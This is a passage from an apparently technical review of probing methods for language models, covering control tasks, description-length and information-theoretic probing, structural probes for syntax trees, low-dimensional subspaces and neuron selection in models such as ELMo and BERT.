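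The peak in probe accuracy also doesn't show which layer affects the choice between "is" and "are", or whether the network uses the information at all. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) examined 32 models and found that what probes recovered about syntax did not predict how well the models did on tests of grammar.

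## Checking that the probe measures the network and not itself

A probe trains on thousands of labelled examples, so it can learn some grammar from them. When a probe labels "keys" as a plural noun, it may be using number information that the network encoded in the vector, or it may be identifying the word from the vector and applying a label it memorised in training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if the vector preserves the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

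### Networks that have learned nothing

One check is to train the same probe on a network that has never seen any text. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared trained LSTMs with one that still had its random initial weights. Their probes predicted parts of speech (45 tags) and supertags (1,327 tags), which record how a word combines with its neighbours. When the probes were trained on all the data, the one on the untrained network was only 3 percentage points behind the one on the best trained network for parts of speech, and 8 points behind for supertags.

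The gap between the trained and untrained networks grew when the probes were trained on less data. With 1% of the training sentences, accuracy on the best trained network fell by 2 points for parts of speech and 9 for supertags. Accuracy on the untrained network fell below that of every trained network, and below that of a lookup that gives each word its most frequent tag.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising. An untrained LSTM still mixes neighbouring words into each vector in an arbitrary but fixed way, so a probe can learn to recognise particular combinations of words and recall their tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a given word's vector, and these did better on the untrained network than on any trained one.

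Layer 0 and word embeddings are stricter baselines than an untrained network in one respect, because they give the probe only the word itself, while an untrained network also gives it information about the context.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang keep the trained network but randomise the labels. In their control task for parts of speech, they give each word form a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, so "keys" might always be tagged as a preposition. The network cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

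They also tested dependency edges, where the probe must find the word that a given word depends on. In the control version, each word form is randomly assigned one of three rules: it attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

The table gives results for the first contextual layer of ELMo, an LSTM language model from 2018. MLP-1 and MLP-2 are multilayer probes with one and two hidden layers, of 1,000 units each by default. The bilinear probe extends the linear probe to pairs of words. Hewitt and Liang picked the tuned probes' settings by hand for high selectivity.

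| Task | Probe | Default: real / control | Selectivity | Tuned: real / control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | linear | 97.2 / 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.0 / 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP-1 | 97.3 / 92.8 | 4.5 | 97.2 / 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Part of speech | MLP-2 | 97.3 / 93.2 | 4.2 | 97.2 / 81.7 | 15.4 |
| Dependency edge | bilinear | 89.0 / 82.4 | 6.6 | 91.0 / 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Dependency edge | MLP-1 | 92.3 / 93.0 | −0.7 | 90.5 / 84.3 | 6.2 |
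| Dependency edge | MLP-2 | 93.9 / 92.0 | 1.9 | 92.8 / 89.8 | 3.0 |

On parts of speech, the accuracies of the default linear and multilayer probes differ by at most 0.1 points, but the multilayer probes also learned random tags for about 93% of the words, so their tiny advantage could easily come from memorising. On dependency edges, the multilayer probes are clearly more accurate than the bilinear one, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may miss some information about syntax trees.

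Tuning the linear part-of-speech probe meant limiting the rank of its weight matrix $A$. The matrix becomes a product $A = LR$, where $R$ reduces the representation to $\ell$ numbers and $L$ turns those into scores for the 45 tags. With $\ell = 10$, the probe can use only ten directions in the representation. This lowered accuracy by 0.2 points and raised selectivity by 7. For the multilayer probes, cutting the hidden layers from 1,000 units to 10 had a similar but stronger effect.

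Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked better for dependency edges. It raised the selectivity of MLP-1 from −0.7 to 6.2 but lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points. Dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training, was the usual way of restraining probes. It made the multilayer part-of-speech probes slightly less selective but raised the selectivity of the bilinear probe from 6.6 to 16.7.

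Selectivity can also change the comparison between layers. A linear part-of-speech probe reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first contextual layer, 96.6% on the second and 96.3% on an untrained network that used ELMo's word vectors. The second layer was barely more accurate than the untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4, against 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe there must rely more on information about the part of speech itself. The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify from it.

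Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and are harder to apply to whole sentences. They are also awkward to apply to the cabinet experiment. Memorising a label for "cabinet" would not help the probe there, but the probe could still memorise which subject nouns are plural if the vector at "cabinet" contains some information about which noun is the subject. A suitable control would give each subject noun a random label. A simpler precaution is to test the probe on subject nouns that were not in its training data.

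### Measuring effort in bits

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice has to send Bob the labels for a list of representations they both already have. If there are $K$ possible labels, sending $n$ of them without a probe takes $n \log_2 K$ bits. With a probe that gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit for $p = 0.5$ and almost 0 for $p$ close to 1.

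Bob does not have a trained probe, so the two build one as they go. Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe. Both then train identical probes on that block, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total is the online code length:

$$L_{\mathrm{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{i=t_{j-1}+1}^{t_j} \big[-\log_2 p_{j-1}(y_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

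Here $x_i$ is a representation and $y_i$ is its label. The blocks end at examples $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S = n$, and $p_{j-1}$ is the probability from the probe trained on all blocks before block $j$.

This example uses 16 words with four possible tags, sent in blocks that end at words 4, 8 and 16. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Words | Real tags | Random tags |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | no probe: 4 × 2 = 8 bits | no probe: 4 × 2 = 8 bits |
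| 5–8 | $p$ = 0.5: 4 × 1 = 4 bits | $p$ = 0.25: 4 × 2 = 8 bits |
| 9–16 | $p$ = 0.84: 8 × 0.25 = 2 bits | $p$ = 0.5: 8 × 1 = 8 bits |
| Total | 14 bits | 24 bits |

Sending all 16 tags without a probe would take 32 bits. A probe trained on the full list might be equally accurate on both sets of tags, but the real tags take fewer bits to send because the probe learns their pattern from fewer examples.

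Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo with the default MLP-2 probe.

| Layer | Accuracy: real / control | Online code length in kilobits: real / control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits to encode. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of the ten probe settings that Voita and Titov tried at layer 0, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Code length also varied less across random seeds than accuracy did. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one seed (97.48 vs. 97.31) and lower accuracy with another (97.38 vs. 97.48).

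A second version, the variational code, makes Alice send the probe's weights as well:

$$L_{\mathrm{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\big[-\log_2 p_w(y_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

$w$ stands for the probe's weights. Training produces $\beta$, a distribution over plausible values for each weight. The KL term is the code length needed to describe $\beta$ to someone who knows only the prior $\alpha$, a distribution agreed on beforehand. The second term is the code length of the labels, averaged over weights drawn from $\beta$. Training a probe to minimise this total also removes units the probe doesn't need. At layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones. The two codes gave similar results, and the online code is easier to use because it works with an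 ordinary probe.

Code length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. A probe for dependency labels was 94.0% accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer and 90.3% accurate when all the layers above the word vectors had random weights. The online codes were 74 and 106 kilobits long, respectively.

### The argument for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to restricting probes at all. They start from the idea that probing should measure how much a representation $R$ reveals about a label $T$. Information theory calls this quantity mutual information:

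$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the representation, and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains afterwards. For English parts of speech in their data, $H(T)$ is 3.61 bits per word.

Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, so researchers estimate it from a probe's average loss, $H_q(T \mid R)$. This loss exceeds the true uncertainty by the probe's own error, the KL divergence between the true probabilities $p$ and the probe's probabilities $q$:

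$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The divergence is never negative, so a probe can only underestimate the mutual information, and a better probe underestimates it less. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and a representation that contains the answer, and restricting the probe makes the estimate worse.

The next step uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem stating that no computation on a piece of data can add information about something else. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence $S$, so the vectors cannot contain more information about a label than the sentence does. They don't contain less either, as long as no two sentences produce the same vectors, because one could then in principle recover the sentence from them. Therefore

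$$I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) = I(T;S)$$

A perfect probe would thus measure a fact about English, not BERT. The same would be true of a perfect probe on an untrained network whose vectors are all different, which helps to explain why Zhang and Bowman's untrained network did so well.

Networks can differ in how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should define and measure this ease, but they don't attempt it themselves. The measure in *Conditional probing* is one way to do so, because it counts only the information that a particular type of probe can use. A network can increase that amount by rearranging what is already in the sentence.

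They also propose an alternative to control tasks. A control function $c$ changes the representation and leaves the labels alone, for example by replacing each of BERT's vectors with an ordinary word embedding. The gain is the extra information in the original:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

With powerful probes, the remaining uncertainty about English parts of speech was 0.23 bits for multilingual BERT and 0.39 bits for fastText word embeddings. BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of $H(T)$, the entropy of the tags. For dependency labels, the gain was positive in all eleven languages but never more than about 12%.

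In six of the eleven languages, the estimated gain for parts of speech was negative, which the theory rules out. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training good probes on limited data. So ease of extraction affected the results even with the strongest probes they could train.

One criticism of control tasks is that they are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. Another criticism is that a probe should not be penalised for memorising, since people have to memorise words too.

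### Replies to the argument

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues reject. Combining the two equations for mutual information and probe loss gives

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The loss can be low because the representation is informative, which makes $I(T;R)$ large, or because the probe has learned the task well, which makes the KL term small. All real probes are imperfect, so it makes sense to ask which of these produced a good score.

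Zhu and Rudzicz also show that control tasks and control functions have nearly the same error. Both methods compare a real condition with a randomised one, and the error in each is the difference between the probe's KL terms in the two conditions. If the randomisation is perfect and the probe has the same settings throughout, the two errors differ only by terms that don't depend on the representation.

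The experimental support is weaker. They trained probes on multilingual BERT with over 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them by selectivity and by gain. They report that the two criteria "highly agree", but the rank correlations were only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They call this high because measuring the same criterion by accuracy and by loss gave correlations of just 0.06 to 0.18. The correlations between the two criteria are still low, so choosing probes by selectivity could lead to quite different ones than choosing by gain.

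Another approach is to report a probe's accuracy and complexity together. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) trains many probes on each representation and plots the best accuracy at each level of complexity. It measures complexity by the size or rank of the weight matrix, or by how well the probe can memorise shuffled labels. The area under the curve summarises the representation.

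The simplest probes predicted English parts of speech best from vectors that encoded only the identity of the word. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, such vectors beat BERT's at every level of probe complexity, as measured by the size of the probe's weights. The result reflects how easy the task is, since a lookup table of tags from the training data was right for 86% of English words, compared with 68% for English dependency labels.

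*Pareto Probing* therefore recommends harder tasks, such as finding the head of every word in a sentence. On this task, the area for English was 0.57 with BERT, 0.40 with fastText and 0.39 with random word vectors. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi. The paper also criticises description length because the variational code depends on a prior that a researcher could choose to favour a particular probe. Its own measures of complexity also involve choices, which can lead to different conclusions.

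### Control accuracy also depends on the network

If control tasks measured only the probe's ability to memorise, accuracy on them would be the same for any network. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* on GPT-2, a generative model, and on a copy with random weights. They used two ordinary probes and a prompting method, in which GPT-2 itself predicts the label after a prefix. The prefix is a sequence of vectors trained for the task while GPT-2's weights stay fixed.

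| Method | Trained GPT-2: real / control | Random GPT-2: real / control |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 / 48.8 | 38.8 / 35.8 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0 / 69.6 | 47.9 / 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 / 74.5 | 13.1 / 7.7 |

Accuracy on the control task fell for all three methods when the weights were random, so it depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the representations as well as on the probe's capacity. A difference in selectivity between two layers or networks can come from either.

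The two checks also give conflicting results for prompting. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained network, which would make it the worst method. But on the random network it barely beats always guessing the most frequent tag (12.6%), which suggests that it learns very little by itself. Li and colleagues trust the random-network check more. However, a prefix works through the layers of GPT-2, and they acknowledge that random layers may prevent it from learning.

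Random baselines are not comparable across papers. Probes tagged 95.7% of words correctly in Voita and Titov's random version of ELMo, which kept the trained word vectors, but only 48% in Li and colleagues' random GPT-2, which had no trained weights. The networks and probes also differ in other ways, but a paper that reports a random baseline needs to specify which weights were random.

### Guessing syntax from meaning

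A probe can pass all these checks and still measure the wrong property of the network. In "the guard opened the cabinet", a probe could label "guard" as the subject because guards open things and cabinets don't. It would then be predicting syntax from the meanings of the words, which are also in the representation.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed such clues by replacing the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in sentences from an English treebank with invented words, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". Where possible, they chose invented words with the same inflection as the originals. The running example might become "The blivs to the drand are". The syntax tree stays the same, and the "-s" still marks the plural.

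Two probes were trained on normal sentences and tested on both normal and nonsense sentences. Each probe predicts the number of links between two words in the syntax tree. The perceptron probe was scored by the share of the tree's links that it recovered. On nonsense sentences, this share fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, but BERT was still 20.4 points ahead of word embeddings that included the word's position.

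The structural probe's score was the correlation between predicted and true distances. The baseline was the most common tree for a sentence of the given length, which requires no knowledge of the words. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next.

Such baselines do well partly because the task is restricted. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees if the links have no direction or label, and some of these trees are far more common than others. If each link also has a direction and one of 36 labels, there are over a billion possible trees.

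The drop shows that the probes relied partly on meaning, but it does not show that the networks lack syntax. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell note that a probe trained on normal sentences learns to use whatever clues those sentences contain, and may do better on nonsense if it also trains on nonsense. They did not have enough pseudowords to test this. The networks were not trained on the pseudowords either, so they may have processed the nonsense sentences less well.

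### Predicting the representation from the grammar

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, separate correlated properties by reversing the prediction. Their encoding probe receives a description of the word and tries to reconstruct the network's vector. It is a ridge regression, like Li and Subramani's probe, but with the linguistic properties as input and the representation as output. They measure its error by the unexplained variance,

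$$UV = \frac{SS_{\mathrm{res}}}{SS_{\mathrm{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

where $SS_{\mathrm{res}}$ is the sum of the squared errors and $SS_{\mathrm{tot}}$ is the sum of the squared deviations of the vectors from their mean. To find out what syntax contributes, they remove the syntactic properties from the input, train the probe again and see how much the unexplained variance rises. If word identity already accounted for everything that syntax explains, it would not rise at all.

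Shen and colleagues applied this method to BERT and to two versions of the speech model wav2vec2. They represented each word's identity with a fastText embedding, and its syntax with its part of speech, dependency label, depth in the syntax tree and position, along with the depth of the whole tree and the length of the sentence. In all three models, removing the word embeddings raised the error more than removing the syntactic features did, but removing the syntactic features also raised it. They conclude that syntax contributes something beyond the words themselves.

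Some of that contribution may not come from syntax, however. BERT adds a code for position to every token's vector, so position alone would help reconstruct the vector. Part of speech could also make up for details of the word that fastText misses. Shen and colleagues warn that a property's measured contribution depends on how richly the input describes it.

The encoding probe can give very different results from an ordinary one. In the original wav2vec2, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3%, but speech sounds contributed more than the speaker's identity to reconstructing the vectors. A property can be easy to decode and still account for very little of a representation. Neither kind of probe tests whether the network uses a property; that requires an intervention such as erasure.

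### What a probe result should report

Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) report a typical check in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*. Their multilayer probe on RoBERTa reached 96% accuracy on parts of speech and 63% on a control task with random labels, a selectivity of 33 points. They trained the probe on the control task for only as many steps as the real task had needed. Random labels usually take longer to learn, so longer training might have given a lower selectivity.

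A single selectivity score is therefore not enough. Along with the probe's accuracy, a paper should now report:

- the scores of a most-frequent-label lookup, of layer 0 or word embeddings, and of an untrained network, specifying which of its weights were random
- accuracy on a control task that fits the property, and how long the probe trained on it
- results for several sizes of probe and amounts of training data, or a description length
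- the variation between random seeds, especially if the claim is about the best layer
- accuracy on words that were not in the probe's training data and, for claims about syntax, on sentences whose meaning gives no clues
- an upper limit for comparison, such as human performance or, as Belinkov suggests, a model trained specifically for the task

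## Narrowing the search from layers to directions, subspaces and neurons

Knowing which layer holds a piece of linguistic information locates it only very coarsely. In BERT-base, the vector at "cabinet" has 768 entries, which together hold the grammatical number of "keys" and of "cabinet", the part of speech and position of "cabinet", and much else. The same information may also persist through many later layers. Replacing the whole vector with one from another sentence changes every property in which the two sentences differ, so a researcher who wants to change only the number of "keys" has to know which direction, subspace or set of neurons carries it.

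### Two ways to find a direction

The simplest method averages the vectors of many plural nouns, averages those of many singular nouns, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$d = \mu_{\mathrm{pl}} - \mu_{\mathrm{sg}}$$

This is the difference of means. The other common method trains a linear probe and uses its weights $w$ as the direction. For a least-squares probe with a negligible penalty on large weights, the two are related by

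$$w \propto C^{-1} d$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries of the vectors vary together. The probe's direction is therefore the difference of means corrected for correlations between the entries.

The correction matters when number correlates with something else. Imagine a network with two neurons. The first is 1 for plural nouns and 0 for singular ones, and the second is 1 for animate nouns and 0 for inanimate ones. In the training data, most plural nouns happen to be animate:

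| Example | Vector | Nouns of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | (1, 1) | 4 |
| keys | (1, 0) | 1 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 |
| cabinet | (0, 0) | 4 |

The plural nouns average (1, 0.8) and the singular ones (0, 0.2), so the difference of means is (1, 0.6). The probe's direction is (1, 0). Both directions separate singular from plural perfectly. Along (1, 0.6), the plural nouns score 1 or 1.6 and the singular ones 0 or 0.6. But the two directions have different effects when added to a noun's vector. Adding (1, 0) to the vector for "cabinet" gives the vector for "keys". Adding (1, 0.6) makes "cabinet" plural but also moves it more than halfway towards being an animal.

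The probe's direction is worse for editing than the difference of means if the network stores the two properties along overlapping directions, as in the "cat" and "happy" example from Garg and colleagues. Suppose the network adds (1, 0) for plural and (0.6, 0.8) for animate, and the training data contain equally many nouns of all four kinds. The difference of means is then (1, 0), the same vector the network adds for plural. The probe has to cancel out animacy, so its weights are (1, −0.75). They work well for reading number, but adding them to the vector for "dog" would remove most of its animacy.

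The difference of means is therefore the better choice for editing if the examples are balanced, for instance with minimal pairs, so that number does not correlate with other properties. For reading, a probe can work despite some correlation, as long as the data include exceptions like "keys" and "dog".

### A subspace for syntax trees

One direction can be enough for number, which has two values in English. A syntax tree is harder to store because it relates every word in a sentence to every other. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a subspace in which the distance between two words reflects the number of links between them in the tree. Their structural probe is a matrix $B$ that turns a representation of $m$ entries into $k$ numbers. The squared distance between words $i$ and $j$ is

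$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

Training adjusts $B$ to bring these distances close to the true ones, $d_T$, in a treebank:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \big| d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \big|$$

Here $s$ is a sentence and $|s|$ is its length. Dividing by the number of word pairs stops long sentences from dominating.

A small example shows how vectors can store a tree. In "The keys to the cabinet vanish", leaving out the articles, the links are vanish–keys, keys–cabinet and cabinet–to. Give each link its own axis, and let each word's vector record the links between it and the verb:

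| Word | Vector after applying $B$ |
|---|---|
| vanish | (0, 0, 0) |
| keys | (1, 0, 0) |
| cabinet | (1, 1, 0) |
| to | (1, 1, 1) |

The squared distance between "keys" and "to" is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, which is the number of links between them, while the ordinary distance is √2. Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better in practice. The squared length of each vector gives the word's depth in the tree, and they trained a second probe to predict depth this way. Of two linked words, the deeper one depends on the other.

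To recover a tree from predicted distances, the researcher links the two closest words, then the next closest pair, and so on, skipping any pair that would close a loop. The result is called a minimum spanning tree. The table gives the share of correct links, ignoring their direction, and how often the depth probe found the root, the word at the top of the tree.

| Input to the probe | Correct links | Root found |
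|---|---|---|
| none (each word linked to the next) | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| the same vectors after an untrained LSTM layer | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 88.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The untrained layer is the most useful comparison, and BERT-large is about 23 points ahead of it.

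In these tests, $B$ could use the whole representation. When Hewitt and Manning limited $k$, accuracy stopped improving once $k$ reached about 64 or 128 in all three models, whose representations have 768 or 1,024 entries. They had expected syntax to occupy only part of the space, since a network must also store many other kinds of information.

### Where the structural probe goes wrong

A network might get verb agreement right by choosing the noun with the fewest links to the verb in the tree. "Keys" is one link away from its verb and "cabinet" is two. In a blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019), Hewitt showed four sentences with a growing number of attractors. The subject and verb stayed close in BERT-large, although some other links were wrong, such as one between "the" and a verb. Hewitt offered this as an illustration and left a full study to later work.

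In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test and got less encouraging results. They trained structural probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, as well as polar probes, an extension that also predicts the direction and type of each link. They tested the probes on ordinary text and on 80,000 sentences generated to vary one factor at a time.

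The distance between linked words in the sentence had the largest effect on accuracy. In sentences such as "The cat quickly and silently walks", accuracy on the link between subject and verb fell by about 40 percentage points when the two were three words apart. Depth in the tree also mattered, and for links at depth 10 in ordinary text, the probes were hardly better than distances between the raw vectors, with no trained matrix. The predictability of the words made little difference.

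Even a single prepositional phrase can cause errors. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tends to link the verb to both nouns. A tree has no loops, so these two links rule out the one between "keys" and "cabinet". For sentences of this type, the probe produced more wrong trees than correct ones. The problem was somewhat smaller in BERT-large, where attention runs in both directions.

The polar probe made more mistakes when the attractor had the same number as the subject, as in "The keys to the cabinets". But an attractor with the same number makes it easier for a language model to predict the right verb form. A wrong tree from the probe is therefore weak evidence that the model has processed the sentence incorrectly.

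Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several causes. Most links in the training treebank connect neighbouring words, which biases the probe towards short links. The models may also store syntax in a form that no linear probe can recover, or may not represent the whole tree accurately. The experiments don't show which of these explanations is correct. The probes still recovered far more links than a baseline based on word order, so they did find some information about syntax.

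### How many dimensions a property needs

Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, asked for the smallest subspace from which a probe can still predict a property. They trained a projection $\Pi_d$, which reduces the representation to $d$ numbers, together with a multilayer probe that reads those numbers. They repeated this for increasing $d$ until the accuracy $S$ came within 5 percentage points of the best probe on the full representation $R$:

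$$S(g(R)) - S(g'(\Pi_d R)) \le 0.05$$

$g$ is the probe on the full representation, and $g'$ is the probe on the reduced one. The table gives the number of dimensions needed in BERT-base. The random tags come from Hewitt and Liang's control task.

| Layer | Part of speech | Random tags | Type of dependency link | Which word is the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 26 | 6 | 13 |
| 1 | 5 | 128 | 6 | 17 |
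| 4 | 6 | 128 | 5 | 13 |
| 8 | 7 | 256 | 5 | 13 |
| 12 | 10 | 256 | 6 | 20 |

Ten dimensions or fewer are enough to distinguish most of the 45 parts of speech, whereas random tags usually need over a hundred. The small subspaces therefore cannot result simply from how BERT's vectors are distributed. The control for finding a word's head needed only 7 to 12 dimensions, perhaps because it has just three possible labels, so it is less informative.

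These numbers depend on the 5-point tolerance. Part-of-speech accuracy rose from 81% at layer 0 to 88% at layer 8, so a loss of 5 points could remove most of what context had added. The probe applied to the subspace is also nonlinear, so the labels may not be arranged linearly within it, even though the subspace itself is linear.

Some subspaces contain smaller ones for finer distinctions. Hernandez and Andreas projected the vectors onto the part-of-speech subspace and, in many layers, found a subspace within it, about half its size, that distinguishes kinds of verb, such as past and present forms. They also found such a subspace for kinds of noun in some layers, but not in layers 0, 1 and 4 of BERT.

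A small subspace can still involve many neurons. The plural direction in the toy network, (2, 2, 1), is one-dimensional but uses all three neurons. To test this in BERT, Hernandez and Andreas took a ten-dimensional probe and repeatedly removed the neuron whose removal did the least damage. They had to keep about 512 of the 768 neurons to avoid a significant drop in part-of-speech accuracy. This is an upper limit on the number needed, since removing neurons in a different order might leave a smaller set that works equally well.

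Directions outside the smallest sufficient subspace may also hold copies of the information, which matters when researchers try to erase a property.

### Choosing neurons

A short list of neurons would be easier to inspect than a direction that mixes all 768, because neurons are the network's own units. *Intrinsic probing* looks for the neurons that encode a property, whereas ordinary probing only tests whether the representation as a whole encodes it.

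Dalvi and colleagues (2019) proposed training a linear probe on all neurons and ranking the neurons by the absolute size of their probe weights, as Antverg and Belinkov (2021) describe in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. The information was spread unevenly over many neurons, with more of it in the higher-ranked ones.

A neuron's weight in the probe is an imperfect measure of its importance. If two neurons carry the same information, the probe may divide the weight between them, so both look less important. A neuron with small values also needs a larger weight to have the same effect, which is similar to the problem short vectors caused for scalar mixing. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) therefore selects neurons by how well a probe predicts the property from them.

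Trying every set of neurons is impossible because 768 neurons form $2^{768}$ sets. A shortcut is to start with the best single neuron and keep adding whichever one helps most. But finding 50 neurons this way would still require over 37,000 probes if each had to be trained separately.

The Gaussian probe needs training only once. For each value $v$ of a property, such as past tense, it describes the vectors of words with that value by a mean $\mu_v$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_v$:

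$$p(h \mid v) = \mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_v, \Sigma_v)$$

To get a probe for a smaller set of neurons $C$, the researcher just deletes the other entries from $\mu_v$ and the matching rows and columns from $\Sigma_v$. The probability of each value $v$ is then proportional to $p(h_C \mid v)\,p(v)$, where $p(v)$ is how common that value is.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied the method to properties such as number, tense and case in 36 languages. In multilingual BERT, 35 of the 768 neurons were enough on average to recover a reasonable amount of the information, and each additional neuron helped less and less. Two neurons largely separated English present tense from past tense.

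Hernandez and Andreas needed 512 neurons for parts of speech, but this may not contradict these results because the two tests differ. Tense has far fewer values than the 45 part-of-speech tags. Hernandez and Andreas also didn't retrain their probe as they removed neurons, so it couldn't make better use of those that remained. And 35 is the number of neurons at which further gains became small, so the score at that point may be well below the best possible.

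The Gaussian probe fails if a neuron's values are far from a bell curve. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, avoid this assumption by training one linear probe to work with many different sets of neurons. Each training step draws random sets, replaces all other neurons by zero and updates the probe. In the formula, the set $C$ is a hidden variable, and the probability of a value $\pi$ is a sum over all sets:

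$$p_\theta(\pi \mid h) = \sum_{C} p_\theta(\pi \mid C, h)\, p(C)$$

The sum has too many terms to compute, so training maximises a lower bound on the probability, using the random sets to estimate that bound. Training also adjusts how often each neuron is drawn.

They compared the probes on 29 combinations of language and property in multilingual BERT, using random sets of neurons. The better version of the new probe extracted more information than the Gaussian one in 50% of comparisons with 10 neurons, 70% with 100 and 99% with 250. With large sets, the Gaussian probe's estimates fell to absurd values well below zero bits. On six of the combinations, however, using a single probe for all sets recovered 21% of the information about the property from 50 random neurons, compared with 36% for probes retrained on each set.

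In multilingual BERT, the 30 neurons most informative about grammatical number overlapped more than chance would predict among English, Arabic, Russian, Polish and Portuguese. The model may therefore share part of its representation of number between languages.

### Good neurons for a probe and good neurons for the network

Antverg and Belinkov point out that a probe's accuracy on its chosen neurons depends on both the neuron ranking and the probe itself. They tested this on multilingual BERT by running a linear probe and a Gaussian probe with each other's rankings, as well as with random and reversed ones. In about half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its best ranking. The Gaussian probe was often more accurate but less selective, which suggests that it memorised more. With only a few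 neurons, the linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own.

They also introduced a ranking that requires no probe. It computes the mean vector $q(z)$ for each value $z$ of a property and ranks the neurons by the differences between the means:

$$r = \sum_{z, z'} |q(z) - q(z')|$$

For a property with two values, this ranking scores each neuron by the difference between its mean activations for the two values. The neurons it picked were usually less useful as input to a probe than those picked by the other rankings.

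The order changed when Antverg and Belinkov altered the neurons inside the network. They shifted the top neurons towards the mean for another value and counted how often BERT then produced the same word with a different value, such as "made" instead of "makes". The table gives this share for layer 12 and the number of neurons beyond which the share rose little.

| Property | Ranked by probe weights | Ranked by Gaussian probe | Ranked by difference of means |
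|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60 neurons) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking, which had done well with few neurons in the probing tests, came last for all three properties. A ranking that works well for a probe therefore may not identify the neurons the network uses.

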